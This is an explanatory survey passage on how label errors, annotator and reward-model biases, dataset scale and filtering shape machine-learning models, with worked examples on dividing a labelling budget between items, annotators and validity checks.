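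The best-known failure in this dataset can happen even when every label is correct. Pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, often treated with a tube called a chest drain. Most of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed a drain. In 2020 Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues measured how well a model ranked images with a pneumothorax above images without one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model scored 0.94 when the patients with a pneumothorax had drains and 0.77 when they didn't. It seems to have learned to detect the drains, although untreated cases may also be smaller and harder to see. Better pneumothorax labels wouldn't fix this. The dataset needs more images of untreated patients, who are the ones a doctor most needs the model to find.

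### Preference labels for chatbots

Companies use annotators' choices between pairs of chatbot answers to train a reward model, which scores new answers. They then adjust the chatbot so that its answers score highly. A pattern in the annotators' choices could therefore affect every conversation with the chatbot.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined a dataset used to train many reward models. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, annotators chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time when the other had none, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when the other had none. The researchers then tested four reward models trained on the dataset, using pairs of answers that differed mainly in a single feature. They compared the models' choices with the majority choice of three people.

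The results only partly fit the idea that the models learned these habits from the labels. The reward models disagreed with people on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, although the labels favoured jargon only slightly. The labels favoured lists much more strongly, but the models disagreed with people on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people in the test liked lists too. A weak preference in the labels may have been enough for the models to learn a strong one, or the models may have favoured jargon before they were trained on any labels.

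The reward models became less biased after training on additional comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. Averaged over five features, their disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. New labels can therefore reduce such a bias, wherever it came from.

Developers build reward models from existing language models. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the choice of language model affects what the reward model prefers. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each reward model score every word in its vocabulary as an answer. One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference labels, one built from Google's Gemma and one from Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love" and the Llama-based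 one to variations of "Freedom".

Among ten reward models, those built from Llama favoured words about individual achievement, and those built from Gemma favoured words about relationships. Christian and colleagues found the same difference in Llama and Gemma before any training on preferences. The difference also persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data. Since the labels were the same, they can't have caused the difference, and training on them didn't remove it, although that training was meant to make the models reflect human preferences.

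African American English also causes problems for reward models, but the labels may not be the main reason. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) used fixed rules to translate 1,843 test questions and their answers into the dialect. After translation, the 17 reward models tested picked the better answer less often, by 4 points on average. One model scored a refusal higher for "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" but scored an answer that gave a number higher for "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

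All 17 reward models also scored the translated answers below the originals. But the translations may have sounded odd, since speakers of the dialect had rated similar ones only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On pairs of texts written by people, nine models scored African American English higher, six scored mainstream English higher, and two showed no clear difference. These pairs aren't a fair test either, because the texts were mostly tweets with no question attached, unlike what reward models normally score. Mire and colleagues suggest that the loss of accuracy comes partly from how little of the dialect appears in preference data.

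### Language models as annotators

Using language models as annotators could replace human biases with the models' own. In *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Okpala and Cheng (2025) had models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 label seven hate-speech datasets, then trained classifiers on the new labels. The classifiers flagged African American English more often than standard American English, and also wrongly flagged it more often. When the researchers mentioned the dialect in their instructions, the language models labeled tweets in it with terms such as "hate" or "offensive" even more often. Human workers in Sap's experiment had become less likely to use such labels when told the dialect, so a remedy that works on people can make a model's labels worse.

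A model assigned the labels these classifiers learned from, so annotators' racial attitudes cannot be a direct cause of the bias. The bias could still come from the choice of tweets. Training one classifier on human labels and another on the model's labels for the same tweets would show how much the change of annotator affects the bias.

Other research measures bias in language models' labels without training anything on them. *Are LLMs Ready to Replace Bangla Annotators?* (2026) tested 17 language models on hate speech in Bangla and found widespread bias and labels that changed with small differences in the wording of the instructions. *Who Speaks Matters* (2025) reports that signs of dialect in a text changed models' hate-speech labels more often than explicit statements of the speaker's identity did, and that larger models were more robust.

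Training on human feedback doesn't necessarily remove such bias. Science News' *AI generates harsher punishments for people who use Black dialect* describes tests in which language models assigned speakers of African American English to lower-status jobs and more often sentenced them to death for murder. The bias appeared even in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developers had used human review to try to remove racism from the models' responses.

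Giorgi, Cima and colleagues (2025), in *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations*, gave language models the personas of different kinds of annotator and found that the models' biases differed significantly from those of human annotators. A team therefore can't use such personas to predict which mistakes a real group of annotators would make.

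## Does a larger dataset dilute bias?

More data should help reduce the bias a model learns if wrong labels are random, or if the model does badly on a group because it has seen few examples of it. But if the way people collect or label the data favours a pattern, more data from the same source should reproduce that pattern more exactly. Relabelling examples is another way to reduce bias, though some builders of large datasets hope that size will do so instead.

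### The error of an average

Suppose that half of all doctors are women, and that a researcher estimates this share by counting photographs from a search engine. The engine favours pictures of men, so only 30% of its results show women. If the researcher counts n results drawn at random, the average squared error of the estimate is

b² + σ²/n

Here b is the bias, a constant 20 percentage points, and σ² is the variance of a single photograph (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21). The second term shrinks as n grows, but the first stays the same.

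| Photographs counted | Bias | Typical random error | Range of 95% of estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 points | 4.6 points | 21% to 39% |
| 10,000 | 20 points | 0.46 points | 29.1% to 30.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 points | 0.05 points | 29.9% to 30.1% |

Large samples also reveal slight patterns. If 49% of the engine's results showed women, 100 photographs would be too few to show that it favoured men, because the random error would be about five points. In a million photographs the difference would be clear, and a model trained on them could learn it.

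More data can still help a model learn about a rare group. If one image in 10,000 shows a particular kind of festival, a million images contain about 100 examples and 100 million contain about 10,000. The festival's share is the same, but the model has about 100 times as many examples to learn from.

Adding data from a different source can also reduce the bias itself. If the researcher adds four photographs from hospital staff directories for every search result, and 48% of the directory photographs show women, the combined share is (30 + 4 × 48) / 5 = 44.4%. The bias falls from 20 points to 5.6 because the directories are less biased than the search results. A source with an even lower share of women than the search results would have increased it.

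### Datasets that dropped human checks

ImageNet's builders paid crowdworkers to check what search engines returned. Other builders made their collections larger by leaving this step out.

| Dataset | Images | Where the label came from | Check that the label fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 Million Tiny Images (2008) | 79 million | The search query | None |
| ImageNet (2009) | 14 million | The search query | Votes by crowdworkers |
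| LAION-400M (2021) | About 400 million | Text attached to the image on the web | A software score of at least 0.3 |
| LAION-2B (2022) | 2.3 billion | Text attached to the image on the web | A software score of at least 0.28 |

Torralba, Fergus and Freeman, in *80 million tiny images*, asked how large a dataset must be for a very simple method to recognise objects. They entered every non-abstract noun in WordNet, the word database that ImageNet also used, into seven search engines. After eight months they had 79,302,017 images for 75,062 nouns. They shrank each image to 32 by 32 pixels so that the collection would fit on one hard disk.

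The researchers knew that the labels were poor. In a sample of 3,526 images that they checked by hand, label accuracy fell over a search engine's first hundred results and then settled at about 44%. They judged existing methods for removing bad images impractical for such a large collection.

The researchers designed their classifier to tolerate such errors. To classify a new picture, it found the 80 most similar images and counted each one's label as a vote for that noun and for every broader term above it in WordNet. An image labelled "chemist" was therefore also a vote for "person". Votes from correct labels could accumulate because those from wrong labels were scattered across different terms. At finding pictures of people among search results, the method did about as well as a dedicated face detector that worked on full-sized images. Its accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers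 enlarged the collection from 7,900 images to 79 million.

This was a good argument for size as long as the errors were scattered. Torralba and colleagues acknowledged that web images have biases, but the example they gave, that objects tend to be large and centered, was harmless.

### The withdrawal of Tiny Images

The software had also searched for the slurs among WordNet's nouns. *Large Datasets* (Prabhu and Birhane, 2020) found images filed under racist and misogynistic terms. VentureBeat reports that nearly 2,000 images were labeled with a racist slur for Black people, and that other labels included "rape suspect" and "child molester". The collection also contained photographs taken up women's skirts without their consent.

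Voting among similar images wouldn't remove this kind of error. If web pages attach a slur to pictures of Black people, those pictures will often resemble one another and share the label, so their votes add up just as votes for a correct label do.

The problem affected more than one dataset. Prabhu and Birhane found that Tencent ML-Images, which has 18 million images, still included at least 315 of the 1,593 categories of people that ImageNet's team had rejected. CIFAR-10 took its images from Tiny Images, but its creators relabeled them.

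After press coverage of the audit in 2020, the makers apologised, withdrew Tiny Images permanently and asked researchers to delete their copies. In a statement reproduced by The Next Web (2020), they blamed the automatic use of nouns from WordNet and said the images were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee the removal of every offensive one. But in an interview quoted in HOLO's *MIT Apologizes, Takes Down Offensive AI-Training Dataset* (2020), Torralba said, "It is clear that we should have manually screened [the images]."

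The statement is right about the pictures but doesn't explain the offensive labels. At two seconds each, one person could have read all 75,062 nouns in about 42 hours. That would have caught the slurs, but not offensive photographs filed under inoffensive words.

*Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) argues that even a few problematic samples cancel the advantage of a big dataset. That is too strong if the aim is average accuracy, since 2,000 images are only 0.0025% of this collection and would barely affect the average. But for the same reason, a good average score couldn't have revealed the slurs.

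### Hateful captions in LAION

LAION built its collections from images and their accompanying text in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. It used CLIP, an OpenAI model that scores how well an image and text match, to decide which pairs to keep.

In *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared samples of 3.2 million captions from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from the English-language LAION-2B. They used software to give each caption separate probabilities of being hateful, targeted and aggressive, and counted the captions for which any of the three exceeded 0.5.

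The share of such captions was 0.298% in the smaller collection and 0.344% in the larger one, an increase of about 15%. The paper's headline figure of "nearly 12%" is deliberately cautious, because it compares the top of the smaller collection's margin of error with the bottom of the larger one's. The share rose by less than 0.05 percentage points, but at these rates the larger collection has about 8 million such captions and the smaller one about 1.2 million.

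Neither chance nor size alone can explain the difference. A larger random sample of the same pages would have had about the same share of hateful captions. Birhane and colleagues suggest that the larger collection drew more heavily on low-quality parts of the web, and they note that its makers had lowered the CLIP threshold from 0.3 to 0.28. The larger collection was slightly worse, but the study doesn't separate the effect of growth from that of looser selection.

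The software's judgments are also debatable. One caption was a plea for readers to tell a man to burn his trousers, and its "aggressive" score of 0.517 was high enough for the caption to be counted. Such mistakes presumably affect both collections, so they cast more doubt on the totals than on the comparison.

### How models trained on LAION classified faces

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) tested 14 published CLIP-type models to see whether the larger collection made models more biased. They used 597 photographs from the Chicago Face Database, in which people with neutral expressions wear identical grey T-shirts. The people photographed had chosen their own race and gender from a short list.

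Each model had to match each face with one of eight phrases, such as "A photo of a criminal". The other options were "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" and "suspicious person". All but "human being" came from a test that OpenAI had run on the original CLIP.

The largest design, with 428 million parameters, labelled 14% of the Black men "criminal" when trained on LAION-400M and 77% when trained on LAION-2B. The table shows, in percentage points, how this design's labelling changed with the larger dataset.

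| Group | "Criminal" | "Suspicious person" | "Human being" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | +63 | −65 | +1 |
| Latino men | +69 | −75 | +6 |
| White men | +54 | −52 | −2 |
| Asian men | +29 | −79 | +50 |
| Black women | +20 | −5 | −15 |
| Latina women | +36 | +5 | −41 |
| White women | +21 | +34 | −56 |
| Asian women | +7 | −18 | +11 |

For Black, Latino and white men, the model mostly replaced one insulting label with another. "Criminal" is arguably worse than "suspicious person", but the share of Black men given one of the two labels hardly changed, so the rise in "criminal" alone does not show that the larger dataset made the model five times as hostile to them. The clearest improvement was for Asian men, whom the model labelled "human being" far more often, and the largest decline was for white women.

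With the larger collection, the two smaller designs, each with about 150 million parameters, instead both labelled men of all four races "criminal" less often, by 10 to 63 points. Both also chose "human being" more often for all eight groups. The additional data therefore made the results better or worse depending on the model.

Accuracy on ImageNet, the usual benchmark, did not reflect these changes. According to the 2023 paper, the large model's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 75.4% with the larger collection, while the share of all faces it labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%.

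The evidence has serious limits. Only three of the designs had a version trained on each collection, and only one of those was large, so a single pair of training runs could account for the reversal. The models also had to choose among eight phrases, seven of them offensive when applied to a person, with no option such as "a photo of a man". Birhane and colleagues write that different labels, wording or designs could flip the results, and that the number of training rounds and other settings probably mattered.

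*DataComp* (2023) reports a similar test of other models, in which the options included labels combining race and gender. These models assigned faces to non-human categories at most 0.1% of the time in any group. The low rate is reassuring about the "gorilla" label, but it doesn't show how often a model would choose "criminal" if it had a neutral alternative.

### Separating the source from the size

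*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) provides a better test by varying the source of the data as well as the amount. It compares OpenAI's CLIP, trained on 400 million private image-text pairs, with OpenCLIP models trained with the same objective on 400 million or 2 billion pairs from LAION. The paper concludes that the source of the data is the main determinant of bias, and that bigger models and datasets aren't automatically fairer. Since OpenAI's data is private, the comparison can't show which feature of the source matters.

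In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to find almost 200 million human figures in the dataset's images and label each one's perceived gender and perceived race or ethnicity. Men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related and negative content more often than expected.

They then counted how often each gender appeared alongside particular categories in the captions. A straight-line fit to these counts predicted 60% to 70% of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. This supports the second prediction, since the models' bias largely followed a pattern in the data. But this is a correlation, and changing the counts and retraining the models would be a stronger test.

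The race labels are less reliable than the gender labels. On 648 images, kappa was 0.64 between the software and human annotators, and 0.65 between the two annotators. The software therefore agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, but neither figure measures whether the labels match how the people in the pictures would describe themselves.

Models trained on larger datasets may also learn biases that don't show up in models trained on smaller ones. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models for the snap judgments that people make about faces. Judgments about invisible traits, such as trustworthiness, appeared only in the models trained on the largest dataset. The more widely a society shared a bias, the more strongly the models reflected it. This is the expected result for a faint but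 consistent pattern, because averaging over more data makes such a pattern clearer, although the models may also have differed in other ways.

### Where more data helps

The best evidence that scale helps comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained models on up to 100 billion image-text pairs, about 40 times as many as in LAION-2B. Scores on many common benchmarks built around Western content levelled off, while performance improved more on tests of cultural diversity and in languages with little text on the web.

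Wang and colleagues attribute the gains in cultural diversity to better coverage of rare concepts. If one caption in ten million mentions a local dish, a dataset of a billion pairs contains about 100 examples, which may be too few. A dataset of 100 billion pairs contains about 10,000. Common Western objects already have plenty of examples, so more data adds little. A team that tested only on the older benchmarks would probably have stopped collecting data too early.

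These are real gains in what a model can recognise. But a model trained on enough photographs of Lagos to identify its landmarks may also have learned stereotypes about the city's residents from the captions. The two results are compatible because adding data can fix a shortage of examples without removing a pattern in them.

Broader coverage doesn't necessarily reduce bias. Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025), in *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?*, tested four multilingual CLIP models for racial and gender bias in ten languages. Their results contradicted the intuition that training in many languages weakens the stereotypes of any one culture.

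### What quality filters remove

Builders of web-scale image-text datasets commonly score each pair with CLIP and discard those below a threshold, which usually improves benchmark results. But CLIP's scores depend on its own training data, so it may give low scores to well-matched pairs that show places or use words that were rare in that data.

*Who's in and who's out?* (2024) examined this filter on CommonPool, the web collection used in DataComp, a competition to select the best training data. The filter was more likely to remove material about LGBTQ+ identity and material from non-Western regions. It also widened existing gaps by removing a larger share of the data about groups that were already under-represented.

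If 10% of the images in a collection come from one region, and a filter keeps 20% of those and 30% of the rest, the region's share falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.27), or about 6.9%. The filter also removes four-fifths of the region's images, including most of the rare examples that made the large collection useful. Wang and colleagues found that CLIP filtering, which builders use to raise performance, can reduce cultural diversity.

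Relaxing the filter isn't a safe remedy either, since LAION-2B had a lower threshold and a higher rate of hateful captions. LAION's makers had tried several thresholds and found that 0.28 "seemed okay in many cases", but chose 0.3 to be cautious. Birhane and colleagues found no clear reason for the later change and suspect that the makers wanted to exceed five billion pairs. CLIP measures how well text fits a picture, so a hateful caption that fits the picture can still score highly.

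Filters designed to catch offensive material also miss some of it. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) examined the captions of images that LAION's own safety filter had scored. About 6% of the captions on images the filter flagged were probably hateful, compared with 0.24% on images it passed. The filter checked only the image, so it missed violent sexual text attached to inoffensive photographs.

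Birhane and colleagues recommend filtering on both text and images, and publishing the raw scores so that users can set thresholds to suit their purpose. They also warn that filters can erase marginalised languages and identities. Before discarding anything, a team can test for this by comparing how much of each region's or group's material the filter would remove from a sample. People then need to review some of the rejected examples, because a difference in removal rates doesn't show whether the filter is discarding abuse of a group or ordinary pictures of its members.

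## What should a limited labelling budget buy?

A team with a fixed labelling budget can label more items, ask more annotators about each item, hire better annotators, or improve the label definitions and instructions. The best choice depends on whether the team wants to train a model, rank several models, measure one model's accuracy, or describe how people disagree.

### New examples or more labels for training

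Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, used 12 two-class datasets to simulate the choice between labelling new examples and getting more labels for existing ones. They hid the correct labels, acquired unreliable ones, trained decision trees on the results and tested the trees against correct labels. On the mushroom dataset, when labels were right 60% of the time and the training set already had 100 examples, more labels for those examples helped more than new examples did. When labels were right 80% of the time and the set had only 50 examples, new examples helped more.

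Collecting several labels per example looks better when the examples themselves cost money. If a label costs 1 unit and obtaining an example costs 3, an example with five labels costs 8 units and an example with one label costs 4. Single labelling then buys twice as many examples, whereas it would buy five times as many if examples were free. At these prices, with labels that were 60% accurate, voting among five labels per example beat single labelling on 11 of 12 datasets and tied on the twelfth.

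Sheng and colleagues did better still by relabelling the examples where the existing labels conflicted and the model was unsure. Average accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly.

Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014), in *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, found that relabelling helped on only five of 12 datasets when simulated workers were right 55% of the time. These were the five datasets with at least 100 features, where a model has more freedom to fit wrong labels. They illustrate this with a model that learns who counts as a senior citizen. A few wrong labels barely change the model if it can only choose one age as the threshold, but it will learn each mistake if it can decide separately for every age.

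The better choice also depended on the size of the budget. With decision trees, relabelling did better at first, but single labels did better beyond about 4,000 labels when workers were 55% accurate and beyond about 60,000 when they were 75% accurate. Voting helps most with moderately accurate workers. A majority vote of three raises accuracy from 75% to 84%, but from 55% to only 57%.

Both studies used simulated errors. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, used real annotators' labels from four language datasets and gave each method 12,000 labels. The table shows scores averaged over the models they trained.

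| Use of 12,000 labels | Offensive language | Inference | Sentiment | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 | 61.3 | 28.6 |
| 4,000 examples, three labels each | 80.4 | 56.9 | 59.8 | 26.9 |
| 10,000 examples, then two more labels for 1,000 suspicious ones | 81.6 | 59.1 | 62.0 | 29.2 |

Giving every example three labels did worst on every task. The last row comes from training a model on the single labels and then relabelling the examples whose labels fitted its predictions worst. Its gains over single labels are small compared with the variation between training runs, so they are weak evidence that this method is better. But relabelling 1,000 randomly chosen examples did worse than relabelling none, which suggests that the choice of examples matters.

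When examples are cheap and annotators are reasonably accurate, one label per training example is a sensible default, with some money held back to recheck suspicious labels. A model used to find those labels will miss mistakes that most annotators share, because it will have learned them too.

### Cheap labels and good labels

Hiring one good annotator can be better than hiring several. If three annotators are right 60%, 70% and 80% of the time and make their errors independently, their majority vote is right 78.8% of the time, according to a formula from Sheng and colleagues. The best annotator alone does slightly better with a third as many labels.

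Good annotators usually charge more, so a fixed budget buys fewer of their labels. Mallen and Belrose (2024) studied this trade-off in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*. They turned existing tests of common sense, science and reading into yes-or-no questions. They priced correct labels at a notional $1 each and a small language model's labels, which were often wrong, at $0.10 each. They then trained a larger model, Llama 3 8B, on the cheap labels first and the correct ones second, and looked for the best mix at each budget.

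| Budget | Best accuracy | Share of labels that were cheap |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three budget regimes. Up to about $64, a team can't afford enough good labels to teach the model much, so it should buy only cheap ones. Between about $256 and $512, a mixture works best. At $257, a mix with 90% cheap labels splits the money roughly equally between the two kinds. From about $1,000, nearly all the money should go on good labels. At $1,025, 30% of the labels were cheap, but they accounted for only about 4% of the spending.

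The dollar figures shouldn't be taken literally, because the budgets leave out the cost of the 8,000 correct labels used to train the small model, and that model's mistakes may not resemble a crowdworker's. The order of the regimes is more useful, and it changed little when the researchers varied the price of cheap labels.

Larger models needed fewer examples. On MMLU questions, 1,024 good labels didn't reliably bring out the knowledge stored in Llama 3 8B, while 256 brought out most of the knowledge stored in the 70B version. GPT-4o mini reached 92% accuracy with about ten labels. Mallen and Belrose call these results weak evidence, partly because they couldn't control how OpenAI trained its model. If the pattern holds for newer models, a team adapting one to a familiar task may need so few labels that experts can discuss every one.

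### How many annotators an evaluation needs

On subjective tasks, developers may want to know how closely a model's answers match the range of people's answers. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) used simulations to study how to divide a labelling budget between the number of items (N) and the number of annotators per item (K).

1. For each item, the simulator draws the probability of each answer, using patterns from a real dataset.
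2. K simulated annotators answer according to those probabilities. Model A also answers K times, using the same probabilities.
3. Model B answers K times too, but its probabilities are a mixture of 70% the annotators' and 30% noise, so B is worse by design.
4. The researchers score both models against the annotators and test whether A's lead is statistically significant. They look for the smallest total, N × K, at which it is.

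The scores included accuracy, which compares a model's most common answer with the annotators' most common answer, and total variation, which adds up the differences between their full distributions. If 40% of the annotators' answers and 70% of the model's are "abusive", and the rest are "not abusive", the total variation for that item is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

| Dataset | Labels needed for accuracy | Annotators per item | Labels needed for total variation | Annotators per item |
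|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety (DICES) | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries (D3code) | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

One or two annotators per item mostly worked best when the metric was accuracy. Dozens or hundreds worked best for total variation, because every item looks unanimous when only one person labels it. Korn and Welty (2026) summarise the work for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise that the usual one to five annotators are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that about 1,000 labels in total can be enough if the team splits them well.

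The advice about the range of opinion is sound in principle, but the simulation understates how many labels it requires. With 120 annotators per item, a budget of 1,000 labels covers about eight comments. With 240 annotators, 250 labels cover one tweet. The simulation can use so few items because B has the same proportion of noise on every item. A real model may handle insults well and sarcasm badly, and eight comments are too few to reveal the difference.

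The best number of annotators per item (K) also depends on the statistical method. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the smallest p-value, the best K for total variation on the same five datasets was between one and eight. They haven't checked the recommendations by collecting new data.

Real annotators also label many items each, so one unusually strict person affects many labels. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, accounted for this by resampling real annotators' labels. When the simulation tracked who had labelled each batch, the number of labels needed for accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500 on the toxic comments, and was 5,000 on the chatbot data. Some scores that compare distributions still needed no more than 1,000 labels in total, but a team shouldn't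 assume that will be enough for its own scores.

Rating scales seem to need many annotators as well. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten responses per item weren't enough for many common scores.

### One budget of 3,000 labels

Suppose a team can afford 3,000 labels marking online comments as abusive or not. Ordinary annotators are right 80% of the time and err independently. Experts are right 99% of the time and cost ten times as much. The team has two classifiers, which are right on 90% and 87% of comments and also err independently. For the last column of the table, suppose instead that there is no right answer and that 40% of people would call a particular comment abusive. The column shows the typical error in an estimate of that share.

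| What the team buys | Chance that the better classifier scores higher | Its measured accuracy (true value 90%) | Typical error in one comment's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 comments, one label each | 98.6% | 74.0% ± 1.6 | 49 points |
| 1,000 comments, three labels each | 95.2% | 81.7% ± 2.4 | 28 points |
| 200 comments, fifteen labels each | 82.5% | 89.7% ± 4.2 | 13 points |
| 300 comments, one expert label each | 87.1% | 89.2% ± 3.5 | – |

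To rank the classifiers, the team should buy one label per comment, as Dorner and Hardt's theorem implies. It should also test both classifiers on the same comments. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) points out that testing models on different items would mix up the models' abilities with the items' difficulty.

To measure accuracy, the team should pay for expert labels. Lin and colleagues assume that test labels must be highly accurate, which is right for this purpose but not for ranking. Single labels give a measured accuracy of 74%, which has a narrow margin of error but is 16 points too low. If the team knew that exactly 80% of the labels were right, it could calculate the true accuracy as (74 − 20) / 0.6 = 90%. But it would need expert labels to learn the 80%, and the correction fails if the classifier repeats the annotators' mistakes. Fifteen votes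 per comment seem to do as well as experts only because the example assumes that annotators make errors independently.

If the team wants to know how opinion divides on particular comments, it needs many annotators for each. Thirty annotators on each of 100 comments would reduce the typical error to 9 points, and 100 annotators on each of 30 comments would reduce it to 5.

If the team only wants to know how divided people are in general, two labels on each of 1,500 comments are enough. Suppose 40% of all labels are "abusive". If people split 40–60 on every comment, two annotators will agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52% of the time. If everyone labels the same 40% of comments abusive, two annotators will always agree. One label per comment can't distinguish these cases, because 40% of the labels would be "abusive" in both.

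*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also supports spreading labels over more items when the aim is to predict how a panel of annotators will vote across a whole collection. On three collections labelled for emotion, this beat concentrating the same budget on fewer items in all 15 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 14. A second label on an item still helped, but less than the first.

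None of these purchases would fix instructions that count friendly swearing as abuse.

Better instructions also cost money. *Task Decomposition for Efficient Annotation* (2026) includes the time annotators spend reading instructions and worked examples in the cost of labelling. Training 50 annotators for 20 minutes each takes nearly 17 hours of paid time, while training five takes less than two. A small team is therefore cheaper to instruct carefully, but its labels depend more on each person's habits.

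### What validity checks cost

The same team could buy several checks on whether its labels are valid. The sizes below are illustrative.

| Check | Size | Cost in ordinary labels |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot | 60 comments, five annotators each | 300 |
| Expert labels on a random sample | 100 comments | 1,000 |
| A second question about the same comments | 200 comments | 200 |
| Comparison between two groups of annotators | 385 labels from each group | 770 |
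| Repeat labels from the same annotators | 100 comments | 100 |

All five would take 2,370 labels, which is most of the budget. But that number needn't grow with the dataset, so a team buying 100,000 labels would use about 2.4% of them. A small team ranking classifiers could still run the pilot and collect the repeat labels. That would leave 2,600 labels and lower its chance of picking the better classifier only from 98.6% to 97.9%.

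A pilot of 60 comments has about a 95% chance of including at least one example of any given type that makes up 5% of the data, but someone still has to read the comments to notice a problem.

A pilot can also show how many annotators the main project needs. *PainterBench* (2026), which tests language models on creative drawing, planned a pilot of 30 drawings to measure r, the correlation between two people's ratings of the same drawing. A reliability of 0.75 requires at least 3(1 − r)/r ratings per drawing, which is five if r is 0.39 and twelve if r is 0.2. *PainterBench* chose twelve, based on the cautious end of its estimates, for a total of 36,000 ratings per question across 3,000 drawings.

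If experts reject 20 of the 100 labels they check, the true error rate is probably between 12% and 28%. That range is narrow enough to show that the labels have a serious problem, but too wide to measure a classifier's accuracy to within a point or two. The 500 checks that Klie and colleagues recommend would cost as much as 5,000 ordinary labels here, which is more than the whole budget.

When an AI model does the labelling, a sample like this can also help set the budget for human correction. *ACT as Human* (2025) tested having a language model flag its own doubtful labels for people to redo. The paper recommends first measuring the model's accuracy, then paying for enough human labels to cover its expected errors plus a buffer. A 10% buffer nearly closed the gap with fully corrected data on four of six datasets and narrowed it on the other two.

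The second question and the repeat labels work best together. Annotators who have judged whether a comment is abusive could also say whether a moderator should hide it. If the two answers differ on 15% of comments, annotators may understand "abusive" differently from the platform, or they may only be inconsistent. Asking the original question again after a week or two helps to distinguish these explanations. If annotators change 14% of their own answers, the 15% difference is almost no evidence that they understand the term differently.

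Comparing groups of annotators takes many labels because the differences between groups are often modest. If 40% of one group and 50% of another call the comments abusive, an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about 385 independent labels from each group. *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for language teaching, reports power of roughly 68% to 92% for its group comparisons, so the weakest comparison would miss a real difference of the expected size about a third of the time. The labels should also come from many people, because with only five annotators in each group, one strict annotator can make the groups appear to differ.

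### Scarce and fallible experts

Experts are hard to find, make mistakes and have their own biases. Sheng and colleagues quote the notes to a medical dataset in which no two of five experts agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. If each case has one right diagnosis, two experts who disagree on 35% of cases must have an average error rate of at least 17.5%, so their individual labels couldn't establish that a crowd was 95% accurate.

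Experts are scarce, which is a good reason to have them label a small random sample instead of the whole dataset. Since they also disagree, it makes sense to have at least two of them label that sample separately and explain their answers. Judging by the notes, the five experts may have disagreed because they had trained at different places. Choosing experts from different places, rather than all from one hospital, would expose such a difference.
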